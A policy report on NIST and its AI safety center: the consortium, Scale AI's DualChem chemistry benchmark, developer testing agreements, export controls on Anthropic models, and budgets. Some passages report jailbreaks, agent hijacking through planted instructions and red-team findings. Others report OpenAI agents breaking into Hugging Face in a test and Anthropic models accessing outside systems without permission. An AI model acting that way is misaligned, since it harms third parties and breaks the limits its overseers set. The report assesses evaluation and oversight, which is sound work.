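The consortium worked in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), and model safety and security. Members met in person for the first time in December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports that they presented findings on a voluntary template for reporting risks, ways to test whether models could help with chemical and biological attacks, and safeguards against misuse. This was useful preparation for guidelines, but a modest output for an organization that by then had more than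 290 members.

NIST had expected to take applications again in 2025 but did so only on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote American AI. Of its six task groups, one drafts text for private standards committees to develop, another works with an intelligence research agency on language models for analysts, and a third revives the earlier work on chemical and biological security. NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August.

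Existing members had to sign new terms, which restrict what they can say. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the consortium publicly only by using a fixed paragraph, and they may repost NIST's announcements. They must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. The cybersecurity center also has an approved text, but it explicitly lets partners refer to its published reports if they don't imply an endorsement.

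NIST has a reason to stop companies from advertising their consortium membership as a seal of approval. But the same rule could keep a civil rights group from telling the public that a task group had ignored its objections. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

### Scale AI and DualChem

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly sells training data to AI developers, got a CRADA of its own, which it announced on 10 February 2025. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described the company as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. Scale and the institute would design tests together, and Scale would run them. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that probably couldn't meet the demand.

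According to Scale AI, a developer of any size could have its model tested and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. A developer could therefore keep a bad result from the government. NIST, by contrast, publishes every score in its face recognition evaluations.

The first benchmark from the partnership, DualChem, came out 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. It covers chemistry that people could use for good or harm, although Scale had mentioned math, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked where to begin. Government experts advised on the scope and categories, chemists wrote 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

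Scale then tested about 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of a 50% score is about 2 points, so a gap of about 17 points is much too large to be luck. The models often recognized that a question could be dangerous but usually answered it anyway.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) also reports a test in which people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain. But someone with a chemistry degree is hardly a novice, and an untrained person might gain much less, or more.

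Fenkell said that the questions were "held out", so no model had seen them. Scale must have had them to run the tests. It is unclear whether NIST also has a full copy and could use DualChem without Scale. In an older standard agreement, NIST counted everything first recorded during joint work as "CRADA data", except proprietary information. If Scale's agreement has similar terms, control of the questions may depend on whether they count as Scale's property.

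### Scale's conflicts of interest

Scale may sell training data to some of the developers it tests. If it used what it learned from writing DualChem to improve that data, those developers' scores could rise for reasons unrelated to how their models handle dangerous requests. No public evidence suggests that Scale has done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

Scale is also testing competitors of Meta, one of its owners. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale, without voting rights, for about $14.3 billion, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead its own AI work.

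Scale AI also profits if governments decide they need more tests. In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), published in May, Scale urged the government to commission outside evaluators and called them "the backbone" of a new system. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale may well be right that the government needs outside evaluators, but a company that sells tests is likely to think so either way. Scale also complained in the May article that developers control what gets disclosed, although in its 2025 announcement it had presented that control as an advantage.

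Scale has used the government's name in its marketing too. Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* advertised "AISI-approved" evaluations on the day the company announced the agreement. NIST's agreements for the cybersecurity center and the new consortium expressly rule out endorsing products.

There are some safeguards. NIST can't pay Scale under a CRADA, and the government picked the subject. Scale also published results for individual models, and its conclusion that the models answer most risky questions is unflattering to its customers. Fenkell said that the government itself had to analyze the results and make policy.

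The test lacks an independent check. NIST could commission, for example, 150 similar questions from chemists with no ties to Scale. If a model scored 10 points lower on the new questions, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points. The new questions might be harder, so NIST would have to check whether scores fell more for models from Scale's customers than for other models.

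NIST could also restrict what its partners sell. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred audit firms in 2002 from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. A similar term in a CRADA could stop an evaluator from selling chemistry training data to developers whose models it tests on chemistry. The AI center's agreement with OpenMined poses less of a problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenMined as a nonprofit whose software is open source, so others can inspect it.

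### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their benefit. A rule can be worth millions to one company but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the company tries much harder to influence it. NIST doesn't regulate, but others turn its documents into rules, so companies have a similar incentive to influence NIST.

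Working closely with industry isn't enough to show capture, especially since Congress told NIST to help American companies compete. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test, which requires that the industry intended to move policy away from the public interest and that its actions helped to do so. Little in NIST's public record clearly meets that test. In the Dual_EC affair, the NSA, not a company, misled NIST.

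### How companies could gain influence

A company can influence what NIST works on without changing its results. The cybersecurity center defines its projects with industry, and NIST dropped the privacy method from the Cybersecurity Framework after companies objected. This is probably the clearest case of industry weakening a NIST document, though it happened in public and companies were free to ignore the framework. In AI, the government seems to have had more control over the agenda than industry. It chose chemistry for DualChem, and NIST selected some of the consortium's focus areas according to "current domestic priorities". Companies may welcome the new emphasis on adoption, but the White House was already asking for it.

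Companies' control of information is the more serious danger in AI testing. The face recognition program avoids it by holding the software and photographs itself, and the cybersecurity center avoids it by working without secrets. But the AI center depends on developers for access to closed models, and it also relied on Scale to run the DualChem test. NIST could therefore reach a mistaken conclusion even if no one on its staff favored the industry.

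People also move between the AI center and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet the institute had tested in 2024. Christina Knight, who recalled the institute's founding as an insider on a Lawfare podcast, later worked on safety evaluations at Scale. In the other direction, Michael Kratsios left Scale's management and became President Trump's science adviser in 2025. His office helped write the AI Action Plan, which gave NIST and the AI center many of their current tasks. Federal ethics rules generally bar new officials from specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, but allow them to make general policy.

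None of these moves shows that anyone made a favorable decision in return for a job. A center that refused to hire from industry would also lose many of the people who know how to test models. Industry ties don't guarantee influence, either. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days.

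Finally, small organizations can't attend as many meetings as large companies. If each of the consortium's six task groups takes four hours a week, including preparation, covering them all would take 24 hours, more than half of one person's job. A company with a policy department can spare that, but a nonprofit with five employees would probably have to choose one or two groups. Members must also sign a legal agreement and name everyone who takes part. NIST helps by posting drafts and taking written comments, so outsiders can respond without attending, but by then the participants have usually settled what the document is about.

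### The 2023 complaint from Congress

Lawmakers have also worried that NIST might favor a small circle of researchers. In December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about reported plans to fund outside research through the new AI Safety Institute. They objected that NIST hadn't announced a competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also wrote that findings in AI safety research were often "self-referential" and lacked review by other experts.

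The dispute centered on RAND, a research organization that reportedly expected to work with the institute. Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the AI safety movement, for work on AI and biosecurity. Critics feared that the government would adopt one donor's view of AI risk. NIST said it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions. Two months later, RAND was listed as one of the consortium's more than 220 members. It received no federal money for joining.

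The lawmakers were right about the procedure, because a competition would have been a small burden and would have protected the institute from suspicion of favoritism. Some of the research deserved their criticism, but if NIST had waited for the field to mature, it would have had few people to ask. A CRADA avoids the problem of awarding money, but it still gives a partner access and prestige, which NIST can grant without a competition.

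### Expertise in industry and the record of the safeguards

Defenders of these arrangements usually point out, correctly, that developers know their models best and that NIST can't match their salaries or computing power. But NIST can choose whose expertise it uses. Starting in 1928, the American Dental Association paid for researchers at NBS who tested filling materials and helped write specifications for them. Dentists buy these materials, so they wanted strict tests. Hospitals and banks that buy AI models could play the same role.

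NIST can also have rivals check each other's work, as it did in the AES competition. Scale was the only company involved in DualChem, so DualChem is closer to Dual_EC in this respect.

Publishing comments and drafts has a mixed record as a safeguard. NIST withdrew its changes to Keccak in 2013 after cryptographers objected, but it didn't act on good warnings about Dual_EC. Publication helps only if capable people read the drafts and NIST takes their comments seriously.

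Balanced membership protects best against capture when it affects who votes. ASTM doesn't let producers outnumber the other voting members on committees that write standards for products. At the International Code Council, government officials cast the final votes on most of the building code, and they kept the requirement for an extra stairway that owners opposed. But in 2021, after builders complained about votes on energy efficiency, the council stopped using that system for its energy code. The AI consortium's wide range of members is weak protection because NIST decides what to do with their contributions.

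Of the safeguards against capture, independent test data has the best record. In its face recognition evaluations, NIST has published embarrassing results about companies year after year because it had the photographs and didn't need anyone's permission. Building such a dataset costs more than inviting comments, and for AI it means paying experts to write new questions. Even a few hundred questions that only NIST held would make it much less dependent on what a partner tells it.

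## Whether developers will give access and act on the findings

Any paying customer can test a released model, but the AI center may also need access before release, while the developer can still change its plans. It may need internal information too, such as how the developer trained the model and what went wrong in the developer's own tests. When the center finds a problem, it needs the developer to act on it. Developers have given the center a lot of access to models, some of it early, but there is much less public evidence that they have provided internal information or acted on its findings.

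### The testing agreements

The first agreements date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart would also suggest safety improvements. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions and are hard to enforce in court. The announcement doesn't include their texts, so it's unclear from it how long the access lasts or how a company can withdraw.

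Both partnerships were continuing under renegotiated memoranda in May 2026, a spokesperson told Axios. The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced that month, also cover testing before and after release. The announcement did not include Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. This access is probably the most valuable thing the center gets, because ordinary customers can't buy it. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the refusals work but not how capable the model is in chemistry. Without the safeguards, the tester can see what help the model would give to someone who got around them or stole the model's files. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators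 can ask questions they couldn't show to most of the developer's staff.

The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. That is a respectable number for a small office, but the count doesn't show whether an evaluation involved a week of automated questions or a month of expert work, or whether it took place before or after release.

### Early access and internal information

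An executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to make early access more regular. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government would measure models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. If a model passed the threshold, the government would ask a participating developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer released it to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and the federation objects that no outside expert could catch mistakes.

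The order relies on developers to volunteer, and little is known about how it works in practice. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized a voluntary testing framework. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

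Anthropic has made the most specific promises about internal information. In June 2026, after a dispute with the Commerce Department, it promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), share its threat intelligence before publication, and let the government test new safeguards independently.

These promises mainly concern misuse by outsiders. None of the announced terms mentions training records or how models behave when a company uses them internally, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a company test. The center would need some of this information to interpret its own scores. Without training records, for instance, it can't easily tell whether a model has already seen the test questions.

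### What developers have fixed

The best evidence that developers act on the center's findings is a 2025 OpenAI post about its work with CAISI and the British institute. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same year that it had redesigned part of its safeguards in response to a broad jailbreak found by government testers.

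Both companies wanted these problems fixed and could fix them without delaying a product for long. Finding a danger that nobody could fix before a planned launch would be a much harder test. No developer has publicly said that the center's findings delayed a release, but this is only weak evidence that they never have, since both sides may prefer to keep such a case private.

### The evaluation of OpenAI's o1

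The center has published few of its evaluations. One of the most detailed covers o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024. The American and British AI safety institutes tested a version of it for abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). According to NIST, they ran separate tests during a limited period and gave OpenAI the findings before the release.

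The American institute gave o1 and several earlier models 40 public hacking challenges. Of these, o1 solved 18 (45%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). The 18 included three cryptography challenges that no other model in the comparison solved. On tasks that involved improving another AI model, o1 scored 48% and the best earlier model scored 49%.

o1's lead in hacking is less certain than it looks. It solved every challenge that the best earlier model did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good and each had an even chance of winning each of those four, one or the other would win all four one time in eight. The challenges were also public, so solutions to some of them may have been in the training data.

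The o1 evaluation gave OpenAI useful information but did little to help customers decide whether to use the model. The institutes published their report about two weeks after the release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but didn't include the results.

### Testing DeepSeek without its consent

CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek to test the Chinese company's models, because anyone can download their weights. It ran three of them on its own computers, compared them with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and published the results on 30 September 2025.

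The best American model outscored DeepSeek's models on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, with the largest leads in software engineering and hacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

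The last comparison may partly reflect how the companies distribute their models. A company that runs a closed model can surround it with filters, but anyone who downloads an open model gets it without those filters and can retrain it to stop refusing. The hijacking result matters more to a business because it affects honest users who simply install the model.

Holding the weights gave CAISI the same advantage NIST has in its face recognition evaluations. It could repeat a test without DeepSeek's knowledge and publish a harsh result without losing access to the company's next model. But it could test the models only after release, it got no information from inside the company, and DeepSeek had made no commitment to respond. CAISI was much more critical of DeepSeek than the American institute had been of OpenAI a year earlier. The models may have deserved the criticism, and examining foreign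 AI is one of the center's official tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that the center is lenient with its partners.

### Why developers agree, and when they would stop

A developer that signs an agreement gets free testing by experts it can't hire, especially on nuclear weapons. It can also tell customers that the government has examined its model, but few customers choose a model for that reason, so developers have less commercial reason to work with the center than face recognition vendors have to enter NIST's tests. In 2024 Anthropic's Jack Clark praised the institute's expertise in a statement to FedScoop. The praise was probably sincere, since a developer would much rather learn about a dangerous flaw through testing than after it has hurt someone.

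Developers also have an interest in avoiding stricter oversight. Sam Altman said in 2024 that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" (quoted in SC Magazine). That same week, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. James noted in Tom's Hardware that the May 2026 agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory reviews before release. Companies had seen such proposals coming for some time, though the reports themselves can't have caused the agreements, which take longer than a day to negotiate.

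Testing costs developers money mainly by delaying launches. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day. If the center tests it during the company's own final two weeks of checks, the company loses little more than some engineers' time. If the center needs another two weeks after that, the company could lose up to $140 million in sales, and more if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. A developer would therefore be most likely to quit the testing program when it delayed its launches but not its rivals'.

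Companies would also have reason to quit if the center leaked their secrets or if they expected politicians to use its findings against them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might be less frank with the center if it expected its comments to reach the White House. A developer could also pull back without announcing it, by keeping its agreement but sending models later, with more safeguards on and fewer engineers available to answer questions.

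### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could get a developer's attention without the center's agreements. On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

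At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that Reuters obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

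The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others with Amazon's report could check it, since most of the models were on the market.

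Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, but it had never applied one so broadly. It did not publish the order or its reasons for issuing it.

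The secrecy made it hard to tell what the government wanted. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

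On 26 June Lutnick allowed some approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release future ones. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

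The center had a part in the resolution. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic had also cooperated with government testing of Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that didn't prevent the order, which left the company without the use of its main product for more than two weeks.

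The department also had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If weaker models really could do the same work, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on added capability. A scale like this would suit NIST, and it would be more credible if NIST decided what the scores mean, rather than the companies whose products are being scored.

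### The White House Accord

The administration's next step, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was much milder. The president and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent committee of the board oversee everything. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

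The signatories of the accord overlap only partly with the developers that have announced agreements with the center:

| Company | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No |

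In December the companies accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. They have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

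Audits could be a real improvement because an auditor can examine internal records that the center may never see. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. In *Schellman CEO*, a November article for Fortune, Desai (2026) argued that the accord has a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one. A common checklist from the center would make the companies' audits comparable.

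### Duties in California and Europe

California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does impose some binding duties. Besides publishing a safety framework, the largest developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a developer to let the state or the AI center test a model.

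The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and in serious cases restrict the model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

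These powers mainly help regulators in California and the EU. They give the AI center no right to the information those regulators collect, although it can read whatever developers publish. Developers already have to report some of their failures to governments that can punish them, which weakens the claim that they will share information only with a body that can't.

### Candor and leverage

Supporters of a center without enforcement powers argue, as Congress did about cyber risks, that companies will tell a laboratory things they would hide from a regulator. The record gives this argument some support, since developers handed over models that lacked safeguards and OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without being ordered to.

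But the center isn't as harmless to a developer as it seems. Lutnick announced CAISI's mission in 2025 and signed the letters to Anthropic in 2026, because the Secretary of Commerce oversees both NIST and export controls. A developer that tells the center about a weakness therefore has to consider that the same department could shut down its product. Suppose it puts the chance of an 18-day shutdown at 5%, and the model earns $10 million a day. The expected loss is

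0.05 × 18 × $10 million = $9 million

for a single disclosure, without counting customers who leave for good. Many companies would rather fix the problem quietly.

So far there is no public sign that companies became less open after June. Anthropic promised to share more, though it did so while the department could still reimpose the controls. By late September, as Mascellino reported, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. But a company has much more reason to admit a break-in that the victim may discover anyway than to volunteer a worrying result that nobody else knows about, and outsiders can't see whether companies still volunteer such results.

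Critics of the center's position argue that access changes little if developers face no consequences. They can point out that the Commerce Department got new commitments from Anthropic in 18 days, after nearly two years of voluntary agreements. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

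The export controls still make a weak case for enforcement. They led to a filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the filter made the public very little safer. By contrast, CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent protected users from a real attack with almost no drawbacks. The department had the power to act but lacked a good measurement of the danger, and its order would have been easier to defend if it had published one.

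In aviation, the NTSB investigates crashes but can't order changes to aircraft, while the Federal Aviation Administration can. The law requires the Department of Transportation to answer the NTSB's safety recommendations within 90 days, so the department can reject them but can't ignore them. The AI center could ask for something similar when it next renegotiates its agreements. A developer would state in writing, before release if possible, what it had done about each serious finding. The center still couldn't stop a launch, but a developer that went ahead would do so knowingly, and there would be a record of its decision if something went wrong.

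## Budget, staff and workload

The AI center gets about $10 million a year, less than 1% of what Congress gives NIST. NIST lost about a sixth of its staff in 2025, and many of its laboratories are in poor condition.

### Where NIST's money comes from

Most of NIST's money comes from Congress, which sets the amount for each fiscal year. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give these figures in millions of dollars:

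| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212 | 212 | 37 | 212 |
| NIST's buildings | 88 | 128 | 88 | 88 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663 | 0 | 275 |
| Total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |

The 2026 total is much larger than the budget NIST has for its own work because it includes earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects and that NIST passes on to outside organizations. NIST's staff have to manage these grants, but the earmarks in the research account include no money for administration, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026). Without earmarks, NIST received $1.18 billion, and its laboratories got $13 million less than the year before.

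For 2026 the administration requested $707 million for NIST's laboratories, and Congress gave them $844 million. For 2027 the House version would keep a program for small manufacturers that the administration wants to end, but would give the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes cutting funding for fundamental and applied measurement research by about a fifth and for quantum research by about a third, with AI the only program to receive an increase.

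NIST also earns some money. In fiscal year 2025 it did $113 million of work for other federal agencies, with the Defense Department as the largest customer. The products that built NIST's reputation cover only a small part of its costs. Sales of reference materials brought in about $22 million, and calibrations and tests about $6.5 million.

### The buildings

Many of NIST's laboratories date from the 1950s and 1960s. The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63% of the research buildings on NIST's two main campuses fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Staff said the problems reduced their productivity by 10% to 40%, and typically by 20%.

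Those estimates come from people who want better laboratories, but some of the damage is hard to dispute. *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (Blatt, 2023) reports that leaks and floods ruined a Kibble balance, an instrument that had helped redefine the kilogram. Power cuts destroyed a $6 million electron microscope. Faulty ventilation and lighting kept NIST from meeting demand for some reference materials, including one for infant formula.

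The National Academies endorsed a plan to spend $120–150 million a year on maintenance and another $300–400 million a year, for 12 years, on rebuilding. The $128 million Congress gave NIST for its own buildings in 2026 meets the maintenance target, but NIST last received money for major renovations in 2018 (Vanek 2026, *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*). In 2026 Congress also put $258 million, about twice as much, through NIST's construction account for other organizations' buildings.

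The Visiting Committee warned Congress about the buildings every year for two decades before the 2023 study, but NIST evidently didn't get enough money to fix them.

### Staff losses since 2025

NIST's workforce shrank by 17% in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. More than 700 people left, only about 80 of them through the administration's main offer of paid resignation. NIST made no formal layoffs, but in March 2025 it dismissed 73 probationary staff. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle semiconductor funding, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025). A federal hiring freeze made it hard to replace those who left.

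The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the face recognition tests, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). In NIST's budget, positions for core measurement work fell from 1,308 in 2025 to 1,188 in 2026, and those at its neutron research center fell from 218 to 194. AI positions rose from 81 to 93, but these cover all of NIST's AI work, not just its AI center.

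Losing a few specialists can matter more than the totals suggest. In March 2026 the neutron center expected to have just enough licensed operators to run its reactor around the clock if its trainees passed their exams. In slides that accompanied Vanek's presentation, the center's director, James Adams, blamed federal pay for the difficulty of recruiting and keeping operators. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) found many leadership posts empty or held by acting managers at the Physical Measurement Laboratory, which maintains the units of mass, time and temperature.

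NIST may also lose many of its guest researchers. In 2023 it had roughly 3,500 employees and about as many associates, including contractors and visiting scientists. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that in February a laboratory director confirmed a three-year limit for noncitizens, and that the limit would include time they had already spent at NIST. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that foreign students couldn't finish a doctorate in that time.

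### What $10 million buys

For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave the AI center "up to $10 million", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. NIST puts the center's base budget at $11 million and has asked for $16 million more. The 34 new jobs in that request allow a rough estimate of what the current budget buys:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
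| Cost per employee | Average salary of $145,500, plus 37% for benefits | About $200,000 a year |
| Total staff | Half of the $10 million goes to pay and benefits | 25 people |
| Testers | 11 people work on guidelines, agreements, management and support | 14 people |
| Work per evaluation | Two evaluations a month, the average up to May 2026 | 7 person-months |

Seven people could spend a month on each evaluation, which is enough to run automated benchmarks and look into surprising results. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the center could do about nine a year. The assumption about pay may be generous, because in NIST's request about a third of the new money would go to pay and benefits in the first year. At that rate, $10 million would support about 16 people.

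Some kinds of testing are beyond this budget. According to the earlier estimate, an uplift study precise to within 5 percentage points would need about 1,480 volunteers. Paying each of them $1,000 for several days in a laboratory would cost about $1.5 million, or 15% of the center's annual budget.

NIST forecasts four published evaluations in fiscal year 2027 without the increase and eight with it, rising to 12 in later years. That is $4 million per additional report in the first year, although the money would also pay for unpublished tests. The forecast may be optimistic, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

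Pay limits whom the center can hire. Most of the new scientists and engineers would earn $143,913 or $169,279, and ordinary federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000. Leading AI companies have advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, not including stock. The center can offer public service and early access to many companies' models, which will attract some excellent people. It will probably struggle to keep them once they have that experience.

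Developers can also cover the cost of computing, since an unreleased closed model normally runs on its developer's computers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits, an unusually large amount. At that price, two evaluations a month would cost $9.6 million a year, almost the center's whole budget. But a developer that supplies the computing can also limit how many times the center runs a test.

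The British AI Security Institute has about eight times the center's budget, according to ABC News, and roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, then shared the results with the company. The budget gap overstates the difference in the two governments' efforts, because the American center can also draw on NIST's other AI staff, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. But those experts have other duties and report to other managers, while the British institute can decide what its own staff test.

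### The National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database is an example of NIST's workload growing faster than its capacity. The database is a free public catalog of security flaws in software and hardware. Researchers and companies report the flaws to a separate program, and NIST adds details such as how severe each flaw is and which versions of a product have it. Security tools automatically read these details to identify what an organization needs to fix.

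NIST generally kept up with the work on its National Vulnerability Database until February 2024, when its contract for the analysts who do that work lapsed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the lapse to 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor, and the contractor became ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but they didn't have one until May 2024, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

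The database also lost about half its funding. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023 but didn't renew its support. The NIST division chief responsible for the database was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred funds only after the work had been almost at a standstill for more than a month.

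In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. To meet that deadline, it would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month, but the inspector general calculated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

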